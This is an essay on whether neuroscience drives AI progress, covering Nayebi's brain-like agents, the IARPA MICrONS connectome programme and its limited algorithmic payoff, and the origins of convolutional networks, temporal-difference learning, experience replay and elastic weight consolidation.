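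O'Reilly's models don't show by themselves that he wants to build AGI, because a model of several brain areas can be a hypothesis about the brain, an early version of an AI system, or both. Byrnes's description of him is better evidence.

### Aran Nayebi's plan for autonomous agents

Aran Nayebi, an assistant professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, is also designing a cognitive architecture. He told Middlebrooks that the grand challenge in AI is "generalized embodied intelligence". He wants to build general-purpose agents that can plan, adapt to new situations and keep learning throughout their lives. This goal is close to a definition of AGI, though he described it in other words.

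Nayebi wants to reach this goal by reverse-engineering the brain. He means finding the algorithms that matter for intelligent behaviour and could run equally well on neurons or chips, not copying every biological detail. To judge whether an algorithm is right, he mainly compares the activity of a model's units with that of populations of neurons.

His provisional design has five parts. Suppose an agent has to fetch a mug from an unfamiliar kitchen. A sensory module would turn camera images into useful information about the room. A world model would predict what would happen if the agent pulled a drawer or knocked over a glass. A planning module would choose a rough route, such as through the door and past the table. A motor module would turn that plan into detailed movements. The fifth module would supply *intrinsic goals*, such as curiosity or something like hunger, to guide the agent when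 nobody has told it what to do. An animal in a forest has to decide what is worth doing without rules like those of chess, which define winning.

Nayebi isn't committed to these five modules. He hopes that comparing such agents with recordings of whole brains from several species will show whether evolution has kept a common design. For now the agents run in simulation, where researchers can give them bodies with realistic mechanics and show them exactly what an animal saw in a virtual-reality experiment. Robots would come later. Middlebrooks warned that many people who have built cognitive architectures found it harder to get the modules to work together than to build any one of them. Nayebi agreed that integration would be hard, but he thinks building a world model for open-ended environments is still a major challenge in itself.

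*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025) tests intrinsic goals with a virtual zebrafish. The simulated fish explores according to its own model of the world, and the simulation predicts both the natural behaviour of real zebrafish and activity across their whole brains. Matching whole-brain activity is a harder test than matching activity in a single area. But fish have a small range of behaviour, and nobody yet knows whether the same kind of goal would keep an agent doing useful things in a more complex setting, such as a kitchen.

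### Testing whether an agent works like a brain

The embodied Turing test compares only behaviour. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025), which Nayebi co-wrote, proposes also comparing a model's internal activity with the brain's. Because even two monkeys looking at the same picture have somewhat different brain activity, the model's activity need only be as close to a monkey's as one monkey's is to another's.

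Let Xᵢ be the recordings from animal i, let Xₘ be the activity of the model under the same conditions, and let M measure how far apart two sets of activity are. The test compares two sets of distances:

Δ_organism = {M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) : i ≠ j}

Δ_model = {M(Xₘ, Xᵢ)}

Δ_organism contains the distances between pairs of animals, and Δ_model contains the distances from the model to each animal. The model passes if a statistical test detects no difference between the two sets and the model's distances aren't systematically larger. For example, if pairs of monkeys typically differ by 0.3, a model that differs from each monkey by about 0.3 should pass, and one that differs by 0.6 should fail. An experiment with only a few animals may miss a real difference, so a poor model could pass.

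Feather and colleagues applied the test to a standard set of recordings from monkeys recognising objects and found that a network from Nayebi's earlier work was already close to the monkey-to-monkey level. The gap between models and people was much wider in predicting how a moving scene would unfold, which is the function of the world model in Nayebi's design.

The test measures how closely a network resembles a brain, not how generally intelligent it is. A network could pass on object recognition while being unable to do anything else, and a very capable AGI could fail because researchers generally don't count a model as brain-like if its abilities are superhuman.

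### Nayebi's work on learning rules

Nayebi has also studied how the brain might learn. Engineers train most neural networks by *backpropagation*, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error. Suppose a layer of the network sends its output forward through a table of connection strengths W. Leaving out a factor for how responsive each unit is, the error passes back like this:

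e_lower = Wᵀ × e_upper

Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, so the backward pathway needs an exact copy of the forward connections at every step. This seems implausible in something as noisy as a brain.

Nayebi recounted how Timothy Lillicrap and his colleagues tried replacing Wᵀ with fixed random numbers as a control. They expected it to fail, but the network still learned to recognise handwritten digits. The method did much worse on ImageNet, a large and far more varied collection of photographs. Nayebi and his colleagues then let the backward connections change, and used a computer to search through many possible rules for changing them. They found rules that closed the gap with backpropagation, didn't need Wᵀ, and kept working in deeper networks without retuning.

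This could help neuroscientists, who now have a candidate rule to look for in brain data. But the influence ran mostly from AI to neuroscience, since backpropagation already worked and the question was whether a brain could do something similar. Nayebi said in 2025 that learning rules were no longer his main interest, because he first wanted an agent whose modules worked well together.

### How large these efforts are

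Some well-funded brain-inspired companies aren't aiming for AGI, at least from what they say publicly. Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who led the work on Meta's Neural Band, started Flourish to develop energy-efficient AI, according to Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026). It later raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). The company says that a server-grade graphics chip uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain. A more efficient chip or model would be valuable even if it were no more intelligent than today's, so on this evidence Flourish doesn't count as an attempt to build AGI.

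Astera's $1.6 billion comes to about $160 million a year if it spends the money evenly over the decade. That is a large sum for neuroscience but a small one for AI. AI researcher Yann LeCun's company, AMI, raised $1 billion in its first funding round to work on world models. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each spend more on data centres and other infrastructure in a typical month than Astera has promised for the decade. Astera can't match the pay at OpenAI and the big technology companies, so it is trying to recruit people who care about its mission.

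How much this matters depends on what is holding AI back. If George is right that the field is missing basic ideas, 30 good researchers could find one that much larger teams have overlooked while scaling transformers. The large companies' spending suggests they believe AGI mainly requires computing power and a long series of engineering improvements. If they are right, Astera is unlikely to get there first. Even a correct idea from the brain might need far more computing power than Astera can afford before it outperformed existing systems. A large company could then be the first to build something useful from it, especially if Astera publishes as openly as it has promised.

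## Do governments pay for brain research in order to build AI?

Governments sometimes pay for brain research to improve AI. The clearest example is the American programme MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks). The intelligence research agency IARPA called for proposals in January 2015 and committed $100 million, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* (2016). Over the planned five years, that is about $20 million a year, an eighth of what Astera has promised for its two programmes.

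IARPA's *MICrONS* describes its aim as closing the gap between human analysts and automated pattern recognition "by reverse-engineering the algorithms of the brain". An analyst who has seen one photograph of an unfamiliar missile launcher may recognise it from another angle or half hidden under a net, whereas image-recognition software at the time usually needed thousands of labelled examples. Jacob Vogelstein, who managed the programme, told Scientific American that an agency might have only one picture, or one example of a cyber attack, and need to recognise the same pattern elsewhere.

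IARPA therefore wanted AI that was better at recognising patterns, but it didn't say it wanted AGI.

### IARPA's bet on the cortex

In his call for proposals, *New funding opportunity*, Vogelstein argued that AI designers had either left out or guessed at the circuits that he thought carried out the cortex's algorithms. These circuits contain hundreds to tens of thousands of neurons. Neuroscientists knew a good deal about single neurons and about regions with hundreds of thousands or millions of them, but much less about the circuits in between.

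He also thought researchers could work out the algorithm from a small, well-chosen piece of cortex, because many theories hold that the cortex processes what we see in stages that all use the same kinds of representation and learning rules. This resembles Hawkins's idea about cortical columns, though Vogelstein claimed it only within a single sense, such as vision. Even if he was right, a piece of visual cortex might reveal little about how people reason or plan.

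A wiring diagram of the brain might help programmers turn theories of how it works into code. Suppose a scene contains 100 objects, each facing forwards or backwards. No system can check all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible arrangements one by one. One theory is that the brain guesses what is probably there, compares the guess with input from the eyes, and revises it. But a programmer who wants to use this idea still has to decide, for example, how many guesses to keep at once and how much to change them after an error. Vogelstein told Scientific American that turning a theory like this into working code involves millions of such choices. He hoped that measurements of real circuits would settle many of them.

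The programme had three phases, and each was to end with a test of the teams' machine-learning algorithms. In the first phase, the teams would build algorithms from the existing neuroscience literature and test whether the algorithms could judge how similar two things were. The second test would measure whether they could generalise to new examples and classify them, and the third whether they could recognise things despite changes in appearance. Results from the brain experiments in each phase were supposed to improve the algorithms in the next.

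IARPA designed the programme this way because it thought ideas weren't getting from neuroscience to AI by themselves. Even while asking people to back this route, Vogelstein wrote that very few ideas about neural computation from the previous few decades had made it into modern machine learning. He blamed differences in priorities, funding and vocabulary, as well as gaps in what neuroscientists knew.

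### What the scientists wanted

IARPA chose three teams, led by David Cox at Harvard, Tai Sing Lee at Carnegie Mellon and Andreas Tolias at Baylor College of Medicine. Some of the researchers shared IARPA's aim. Byron Spice wrote for Carnegie Mellon that the university's $12 million share would go towards understanding how the brain learns and using its methods to make computers think more like humans. Tolias, who later signed the NeuroAI proposal, described the goal as discovering algorithms and learning rules, according to *Unlocking the secrets of the brain's intelligence to develop smarter technologies* (2016).

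Other researchers in the programme mainly wanted a map of the connections between neurons. The Allen Institute (2016) said its $18.7 million contract would help show how the activity of cortical networks depends on these connections. Clay Reid, who led its part of the work, had wanted such a map since he was a student. In 1979 Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, wrote that it was no use asking for "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue" together with the firing of all its neurons. Reid told GeekWire in April 2025 that he had set out to prove Crick wrong. On the programme's AI goal, Reid said the circuit might "perhaps" inspire new designs for machine learning.

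Jeff Lichtman, whose Harvard laboratory planned to image the tissue for Cox's team, didn't think the project could fail. He told Scientific American that the brain is real and complicated and that nobody had seen it at this level of detail, and asked, "What's the risk in that?" That is reasonable for an anatomist, but IARPA had promised its intelligence agencies better software. It would be disappointed by a superb map that led to no better algorithms, even though Lichtman would consider the map a triumph.

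David Mumford, a mathematician who supervised Lee's doctorate but wasn't part of the programme, predicted something like this in 2016. He had dreamed of having such recordings and thought one of these teams might well produce them, but he was "a little more skeptical" that anyone could transfer the information to artificial neural networks.

Funders and researchers can have different aims, which makes it hard to count who is "trying to build AI". A microscopist on MICrONS could truthfully say that she wasn't, even though IARPA was paying her for that purpose. Her intentions would matter less because IARPA required every team to include people whose job was to turn results like hers into software.

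### Programmes with other aims

MICrONS was part of the BRAIN Initiative, which President Obama launched in 2013 to understand brain diseases and develop new technology, treatments and cures. MICrONS had an AI goal, but that does not make the whole initiative AI funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which runs much of the initiative, helped pay for the parts of MICrONS that served its own mission.

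The NIH is now funding BRAIN CONNECTS, the successor to MICrONS. It aims to produce a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain, which is about 500 times larger than the MICrONS sample, and a less detailed one of the human brain. In *From the BRAIN Director* (2025), John Ngai, who directs the NIH BRAIN Initiative, says that rich datasets will help researchers develop treatments for faulty circuits. He also expects the results to inform AI, but as one benefit among several. The mapping has continued under a health agency whose main reason for funding it differs from IARPA's.

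The European Union's $2 billion Human Brain Project started with simulation. Cox told Scientific American that MICrONS would look at a real brain before anyone tried to simulate one, which was almost the opposite approach. Simulating the brain is closer to whole brain emulation than to brain-like AGI, although it could in principle help with either.

The US National Science Foundation funds research on the brain and AI together. For example, one contributor to the main MICrONS paper belonged to the foundation's AI Institute of Artificial and Natural Intelligence. That affiliation doesn't show which field the foundation expects to benefit more.

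China also funds brain research on a national scale, but evidence of its government's aims has to come from Chinese plans and budgets, not from the American record. An official statement that mentions brain-inspired AI would be weak evidence of a plan to build AGI, since IARPA's programme was entirely about brain-inspired AI but had a much narrower goal.

### How the teams mapped a cubic millimetre

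The Baylor team, which included the Allen Institute and Princeton, made the map that MICrONS published. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) explain how they made it from a single mouse in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*.

The Baylor researchers used a mouse whose neurons contained a protein that glows more brightly when they fire. They held its head still above a treadmill and showed it clips from films and sports videos, computer-generated movement through scenes, and artificial patterns. In 14 sessions, each with about 84 minutes of video, they recorded the activity of roughly 76,000 neurons.

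They then shipped the mouse to the Allen Institute in Seattle, where researchers cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. People watched the cutting machine around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it, because losing several slices in a row could have made it impossible to follow fibres across the gap. Five electron microscopes took about six months to photograph the slices and produced two petabytes of images. At Princeton, neural networks aligned the images, traced the cells from slice to slice, and marked the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another.

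The software found 524 million synapses. When people checked small samples by hand, they estimated that 96% of the synapses it reported were real and that it had found 89% of the real ones. It was worse at tracing axons, the long, thin fibres that carry a neuron's output. By September 2024, people and automated tools had made more than a million corrections, but only 1,433 of the about 84,000 neurons that the team had separated from their neighbours had proofread axons. An engineer trying to copy the entire circuit into a computer would therefore be missing many of its connections.

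A more serious limitation for AI is that the map shows the circuit at only one moment. In 2016 the teams planned to record rodents performing perception and learning tasks, but the mouse in the published dataset only watched videos. The researchers could map its wiring only once, after its death. The map therefore shows the result of learning, as would the recordings Astera plans to make, but IARPA also wanted the learning rules.

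### What the papers of April 2025 reported

Ten papers appeared in *Nature* and related journals in April 2025. The one most directly relevant to algorithms, *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025), examines which neurons connect to which. It identified 4,811 neurons that received signals from 148 neurons whose axons people had proofread.

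A neuron can only connect to cells that its axon comes near, so Ding and colleagues compared these partners with neurons that lay within five thousandths of a millimetre of the axon but formed no synapse with it. The partners were more likely to respond to the same things in the videos as the axon's own neuron. This "like-to-like" rule held within and between visual areas, including for connections that carry signals back to earlier stages. What the neurons responded to predicted the synapses, but the part of the visual field they responded to generally did not improve the prediction once the researchers had accounted for how close the fibres were.

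They also found that neurons receiving signals from the same cell resembled one another even more than this rule would predict.

Ding and colleagues then trained a standard artificial network of 1,000 units, with connections running in loops, to classify simple images. Its wiring developed both patterns to about the same degree as in the mouse. Removing like-to-like connections reduced the network's accuracy more than removing randomly chosen connections of equal strength.

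This is good evidence that the pattern is useful, and an impressive result for neuroscience. But engineers have little to gain from copying the rule, because ordinary training already produces it. The network and the brain converged on the same solution, and the network helped explain the brain.

Other results may be harder to get from ordinary training. For example, the researchers found that different types of inhibitory neuron, which dampen the activity of other cells, target different parts of the circuit. An engineer could build a network with similarly specialised units and test whether it learns from fewer examples. Bae and colleagues summarise the accompanying papers' findings on cell types, wiring and visual responses, but they don't list a better machine-learning algorithm.

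### What became of the machine-learning goal

IARPA says that in mid-2019, before the map was finished, MICrONS gave the first proof of concept that an algorithm informed by the brain "can outperform the state of the art". IARPA doesn't name the algorithm or say what it outperformed.

A likely candidate is the work of Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, which IARPA funded and Tolias helped to write. They showed thousands of photographs to mice and recorded the responses in the visual cortex. They then trained an image classifier to do two things at once, by minimising

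L = L_task + α × L_similarity

L_task is the penalty for misclassifying images. L_similarity is the penalty for representing images as more or less alike than the mouse cortex does, and α sets its weight. If photographs of a fox and a dog produced similar activity in the mouse cortex, the network would be penalized for representing them very differently.

With the heaviest random noise added to the images, this network classified about 50% correctly, compared with about 20% for an ordinary one. It was also somewhat harder to fool with tiny, deliberate changes to an image, and on one standard measure the typical change needed rose from 0.0025 to 0.0034. But the best existing defence scored 0.029, more than eight times as high. Li and colleagues acknowledged this, and pointed out that this defence took a lot of computing to train and did worse against kinds of attack it hadn't been trained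 on. If this was IARPA's proof of concept, "the state of the art" must have meant something like a standard network without a specialised defence.

This still looks like direct transfer, because using measurements from a brain to train an AI system improved it. *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021) reported a similar gain with data from monkeys. But Li and colleagues used only recordings of activity and didn't need to know how any of the neurons connected, so their result doesn't show whether the expensive wiring map was useful for AI.

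A group at Harvard later found that the recordings weren't necessary either. In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) noticed that the mouse-based similarities closely tracked a much simpler measure, the pixel-by-pixel similarity of two images (the correlation was 0.83). They kept the training method but replaced the mouse data with a crude rule. In most of their experiments, they trained the network to treat two images as alike if their pixel similarity was above 0.8, as opposites if it was below −0.8, and as unrelated otherwise. Their network resisted noise and one of the main types of attack about as well as the one trained with mouse data, though both failed against another type.

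Attias and colleagues still call their method brain-inspired, with some justification, since they might never have tried it without the mouse experiment. The brain's contribution would then be loose inspiration. Their result is also a reason for caution about similar successes. Li and colleagues had included sensible controls, such as shuffling the mouse data, and the real data did better, but it took another five years for anyone to show that a few lines of arithmetic worked as well.

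IARPA's final account of the programme, *MICrONS* (2022), says the teams delivered neuroscience-informed algorithms that were more robust to noise on difficult visual problems. The original goals also included learning from a single example and sorting data without labels, "aiming towards human-like proficiency". IARPA reports no results for either goal and gives no scores from the tests that were supposed to end each phase.

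Ngai is more positive. He writes that the answer to IARPA's original question, whether AI can improve by learning how the brain learns, is now "closer to 'yes'". But he supports this with a prediction that the new findings will "likely" inform AI. David Markowitz, who managed the programme after Vogelstein, called the 2025 papers "a watershed moment for neuroscience".

So far, AI has contributed more to the map than it has gained from it. Neural networks traced the cells and found the synapses, and another network predicted how the mouse's neurons would respond to new videos. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes how researchers used that network to relate what neurons do to their structure. Reid told GeekWire that people still hadn't verified every connection and would need further advances in machine learning to do so.

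## Did the main ideas in AI come from brain research?

Some of the main ideas in AI came partly from brain research. In most of these cases, researchers got the idea for a general arrangement from the brain and used mathematics or engineering to make it practical.

*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) makes the best-known argument that AI owes more to brain research than this. It argues that two central methods of modern AI "took root in ideas from neuroscience": deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (Gershman, 2024) reviews the history and concludes that AI researchers took only loose inspiration from the brain, and that neuroscientists mostly borrowed their ideas from AI.

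Four DeepMind researchers wrote the 2017 review, and the company's founders saw understanding the brain and building intelligent machines as a single project. Samuel Gershman runs a computational neuroscience laboratory at Harvard, so his conclusion goes against his own field's interests.

Hassabis and colleagues also define neuroscience more broadly than Gershman does, including psychology and the study of behaviour. When Gershman debated the question with Christopher Summerfield, who co-wrote the 2017 review, on Brain Inspired's *BI 095 Chris Summerfield and Sam Gershman* (2021), he said that he meant "actual biology", not psychology. An idea that came from watching rats press levers would therefore count as neuroscience for Hassabis but not for Gershman.

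### The first artificial neurons

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described networks of simplified neurons. Each neuron added up its inputs and fired if the total reached a threshold. A neuron with a threshold of 2 and two inputs worth 1 each fires only when both are active, which is the logical operation AND. With a threshold of 1, it computes OR. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a network that learned to classify patterns by adjusting its connections when it made a mistake.

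Physiologists already knew that neurons combine many inputs and then either fire or don't, so this looks like direct transfer of a much simplified mechanism. The computer scientist Shimon Ullman points out that when Alan Turing asked in 1950 whether machines could think, nervous systems were the only known systems that carried out complex computations. Researchers had few other examples to draw on. Gershman calls even this case loose inspraation, and whether it counts as inspiration or direct transfer depends partly on how much simplification you allow. Most of today's networks have dropped the all-or-nothing firing but kept the weighted inputs.

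Backpropagation, which later made it possible to train networks with several layers, has a weaker claim to come from brain research. It is an application of calculus, and nobody derived it from brain recordings. Hassabis and colleagues link it to brain research mostly through the people who saw its importance. They say a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists in the 1980s, who called their approach parallel distributed processing, were the first to appreciate what backpropagation meant for the study of intelligence.

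### What Hubel and Wiesel recorded

The usual example of an AI design taken from the brain is the *convolutional network*, which recognises images by passing small filters over them. These networks came to dominate computer vision in the 2010s, but their history begins with experiments on the visual cortex of cats.

In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while shining patterns of light into the cats' eyes. They first tried small round spots, which work well on cells in the retina, but the cortical cells did not respond. One day in 1958 they inserted a glass slide with a black dot into the instrument, and a cell "went off like a machine gun", as Hubel later put it (quoted in *The life of the cortical column*). The cell was responding to the faint moving shadow of the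 slide's edge, not to the dot.

They then studied 45 cells closely, for two to nine hours each. One responded strongly to a vertical slit of light, one degree wide and eight degrees long, but didn't respond at all when they turned the slit on its side. A large spot of light that covered the whole area had no effect either.

They explained this by mapping each cell's *receptive field*, the region of the retina where light changes the cell's firing. Light on a long vertical strip excited this cell, and light on either side of the strip inhibited it. A vertical slit of light filled the strip without reaching the sides. A horizontal slit covered a little of the strip and more of the sides, so the excitation and inhibition cancelled out.

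Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, sorted another 303 cells into two kinds. In 233 "simple" cells, a map of the exciting and inhibiting regions roughly predicted what the cell would respond to, and the response depended heavily on the position of the slit or edge. The responses of the other 70, which they called "complex", depended on orientation but much less on position. One of these cells responded to a vertical edge almost anywhere in a region about 16 degrees across.

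Hubel and Wiesel proposed a hierarchy in which simple cells feed complex cells, and complex cells feed others that are more selective still. In this scheme, a complex cell receives input from several simple cells that prefer the same orientation at neighbouring positions, and it fires when any of them does. When they later described their work on monkeys, they called the hierarchy a "possibly over-simplified concept" (Hubel and Wiesel, 1968).

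### What Fukushima took, and what he added

Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, had already built a network called the cognitron, but it treated a pattern in a new position as a new pattern. In *Neocognitron* (1980), he set out to fix this with a new network whose structure he took from Hubel and Wiesel's work.

The neocognitron alternates two kinds of layer. S-cells, which correspond to simple cells, detect a feature in a small part of the image. C-cells, which correspond to complex cells, respond if at least one S-cell in a small neighbourhood detects the feature. If a stroke moves slightly, a different S-cell detects it but the same C-cell responds. The output goes to another pair of layers, which detects combinations of features over a larger area. In the last layer, each cell responds to one shape wherever it appears in the image.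 Hubel and Wiesel hadn't traced the hierarchy that far, so Fukushima had to guess that the later stages worked in the same way.

He arranged the S-cells in groups, or planes, and gave every cell in a plane the same set of input connections, shifted to a different place. In a modern convolutional network this becomes a filter, a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position. Leaving out some details, the output at position (i, j) is

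y(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) × x(i + a, j + b)

Here x is the brightness of each pixel, and the sum runs over the positions (a, b) in the filter. The weights w don't depend on i or j, so the network checks for the same pattern at every position in the image.

If an image is 28 pixels square and a filter is 5 pixels square, the filter fits in 24 positions across and 24 down, or 576 in total. With shared weights, the network has to learn 25 numbers for the filter. If each position had its own weights, it would have to learn 576 × 25 = 14,400. It would also have to learn to recognise a horizontal stroke separately at each position, because an example in the top left corner wouldn't change the weights used in the bottom right.

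In the neocognitron, a change to one S-cell's connections has to be copied to every other cell in its plane. The brain doesn't seem to do this, since each neuron has its own synapses. Fukushima admitted that it was "not known" whether real synapses develop this way, or by what mechanism they could. The best support he could offer was that fish and amphibians regrow the connections between eye and brain in an orderly arrangement.

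Gershman argues that the recordings contradicted Fukushima's use of identical filters from the start. The cells in the 1959 experiments differed in the shape and balance of their receptive fields, in total size (from about 4 to 10 degrees), and in how strongly each eye drove them. Fukushima's design can accommodate some of this variety, because a layer can contain many filters, including lopsided ones. Systematic changes across the visual field are harder to accommodate. Receptive fields get larger away from the centre of gaze, whereas a shared filter is the same size everywhere. Gershman supports this point with a 1974 study that Fukushima didn't mention. But Hubel and Wiesel had already reported the change in size in 1962, in a paper that Fukushima did cite, so Gershman's case is slightly stronger than he makes it.

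In 1989, Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a convolutional network with backpropagation to read handwritten digits. Such networks became the dominant method in computer vision about two decades later, once computers were powerful enough and collections of labelled images were large enough.

The alternating layers are a good example of an idea passing directly from brain research to AI. The biological finding came first, Fukushima named it as his source, and his S-cells and C-cells do roughly what simple and complex cells do. He adopted the shared weights as an engineering assumption, without evidence from the brain, and they did much to make the method practical. Hassabis and colleagues are right that recordings from the visual cortex shaped these networks, but Gershman is also right that copying the recordings more faithfully would have made the networks harder to train.

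### Temporal-difference learning

A reinforcement learning system often has to make many decisions before it finds out whether they were any good. One solution is to wait for the final result and then revise every prediction that led to it. *Temporal-difference learning* revises each prediction as soon as the next one is available. The size of the correction depends on the prediction error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

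V(s) is the reward the system expects from its current situation s, r is any reward it gets in the next step, and V(s′) is what it expects from the situation it arrives in. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a robot is looking for its charger. It values the corridor it is in at 0.5, then turns a corner into a hall that it values at 0.8. It hasn't found the charger yet, so r = 0. If γ is 0.9,

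δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22

The corridor was better than the robot had estimated. If the robot corrects its estimates by a tenth of the error each time, it raises the corridor's value from 0.5 to 0.522, so it has learned something about the corridor without reaching the charger.

Temporal-difference learning has close links to experiments on animals. If a dog learns that a bell means food, and then that a light means the bell, it may start to salivate at the light, even though the light has never come with food. Temporal-difference learning naturally explains this effect, called second-order conditioning, because the bell has acquired a value and the light can gain value from the bell. Hassabis and colleagues say that the development of these methods was "inextricably intertwined" with such research.

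Gershman tests this by looking at the order of events. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who did most to develop the theory, published a major paper on conditioning in 1981. Sutton set out temporal-difference learning in full in 1988, and in 1990 the pair published a second account of conditioning that used it. Both accounts drew on largely the same experiments. Gershman argues that if the animal data had been a powerful source of inspiration, Sutton and Barto should have found the algorithm by 1981. Instead, they spent the years between working out what problem a learner faces, and then used the answer to improve their models of animals.

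This shows that the data weren't enough to produce the algorithm, though they may still have been necessary. Sutton and Barto may have learned from second-order conditioning what a good learning rule should be able to do, even if they didn't learn how to make one. But engineers could also reach the idea without studying animals. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM used an early form of the same method in a draughts program, which adjusted its assessment of a position to agree better with its assessment of positions a few moves later. Samuel didn't have a general theory of why this worked, and Sutton and Barto later supplied one.

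The biological evidence came last. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that certain monkey neurons, which release the chemical dopamine, signal something very like δ. If a drop of juice is worth 1 and there is no discount, a surprise drop gives δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the neurons fire in a burst. Once the monkey has learned that a light predicts the juice, the neurons respond to the light instead. When the juice arrives as expected, δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and their firing hardly changes. If the experimenter withholds the juice, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the neurons briefly stop firing at about the time it was due.

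This is one of the most admired results in computational neuroscience, and it is a clear case of convergence. Temporal-difference learning was almost a decade old, and a program that used it had already learned to play backgammon at an expert level, when neuroscientists took the equation from AI and found that it explained their recordings. The algorithm owes something to psychology, so it counts as loose inspiration under Hassabis's broad definition. Under Gershman's narrower definition, brain research contributed almost nothing to its invention.

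### Experience replay

Gershman examined only convolutional networks and reinforcement learning in detail. Some of the strongest claims by Hassabis and colleagues are about later work, much of it DeepMind's own.

DeepMind's DQN, which learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels, used *experience replay*. As the system plays, it stores records of what it saw, what it did, what reward it got and what it saw next, and it trains on a random selection of these records. If it trained only on the latest frames, it might spend several minutes learning about one part of a game and damage what it had learned about the rest. Mixing old and new experience prevents this, and lets the system learn from the same event more than once.

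According to the 2017 review, this was "directly inspired" by a theory of how two memory systems in the brain work together. The hippocampus stores an experience after a single exposure. During sleep or rest, it replays the experience, and the neocortex gradually absorbs it. Recordings from animals support the idea of replay, because patterns of brain activity that accompanied an event reappear afterwards.

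The dates don't fit a direct transfer from the theory to AI. The review cites a theory from 1995, but the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had already described experience replay, under that name, in 1992. He wanted reinforcement learning systems to make better use of scarce experience. The theory may well have encouraged DeepMind's researchers to revive the technique for DQN two decades later, since several of them, including Hassabis, were neuroscientists who worked on memory. If so, brain research gave them a reason to choose a method that already existed.

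The theory also came partly from AI. Hassabis and colleagues explain that the researchers who developed it were trying to solve a problem seen in artificial networks, which tend to forget one task when they learn another. According to the theory, the brain avoids this by keeping a fast memory system and a slow one. Researchers at DeepMind later applied the idea to artificial networks.

There is a stronger case that *episodic control*, a less famous technique, came from neuroscience. In 2007 the theoretical neuroscientists Máté Lengyel and Peter Dayan argued that when an animal has little experience of a place, it does best to remember what worked before and repeat it. In 2016 DeepMind built a system that did this. For each possible action, it kept a list of past situations and the best score that followed each one. In a new situation, it found the most similar memories for each action and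 averaged their scores. If its three closest memories of jumping had scores of 8, 10 and 12, and its three closest memories of ducking had scores of 4, 5 and 6, it jumped, because jumping had the higher average.

The system learned much faster than ordinary deep reinforcement learning early in training, as the theory predicted. The theory came first, and its mechanism matches the system's. But DeepMind mainly took a mathematical argument about when such a memory is useful, which Lengyel and Dayan had made with the hippocampus in mind. Whether that counts as a finding about the brain depends on how much the argument relied on facts about the brain.

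### Elastic weight consolidation

DeepMind's other answer to forgetting was *elastic weight consolidation*. When a network has learned task A and starts on task B, the method makes it harder to change the connections that matter for A. The network minimises

L = L_B + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_B is the network's error on the new task, θᵢ is the current strength of connection i, and θᵢ* is the strength it had after task A. Fᵢ measures how much the network's performance on A depends on that connection, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Hassabis and colleagues compare the effect to a spring that pulls each connection back towards its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important connections.

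For example, if λ = 1 and two connections each change by 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × 10 × 0.25 = 1.25 for a connection with F = 10 and 0.0125, a hundred times less, for one with F = 0.1. Training on the new task will therefore change the second connection rather than the first where possible.

The review cites experiments in which animals learned a task while researchers watched individual synapses through a microscope. Some synapses grew larger and stronger and then became harder to change, and they stayed enlarged for months while the animals learned other things. When researchers reversed these changes, the animals forgot the task. Neuroscientists had also proposed a model in which a synapse moves through a series of states, each harder to alter than the last.

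This is the best case of direct transfer among DeepMind's own examples. The experiments and the model came before the algorithm, which uses the same principle of slowing learning in the connections that hold old knowledge. Hassabis and his co-author Dharshan Kumaran also helped write the paper that introduced the method, so they knew first-hand where it came from, but they had an interest in telling the story this way.

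However, the experiments didn't show how to calculate F for a connection in a computer. DeepMind's researchers got that formula from Bayesian statistics, by treating what the network learned from task A as a starting belief about the right settings for task B. A statistician who had never heard of the experiments could have derived the same penalty. The method also didn't solve the problem, since continuous learning was still on McCaleb's list of things that current AI can't do when he hired George in 2026.

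### Attention

Attention would be the most important borrowing of all if the claim held up, because transformers depend on it.

Hassabis and colleagues begin with vision. People and other primates look at one part of a scene in detail, then another. A 2014 DeepMind network similarly took a detailed "glimpse" of part of an image, then chose where to look next. This let it ignore irrelevant objects and reduced the computing it needed. Neuroscientists had been building models of visual attention since the 1980s, and the resemblance is close enough that this could fairly count as a direct transfer from neuroscience to AI.

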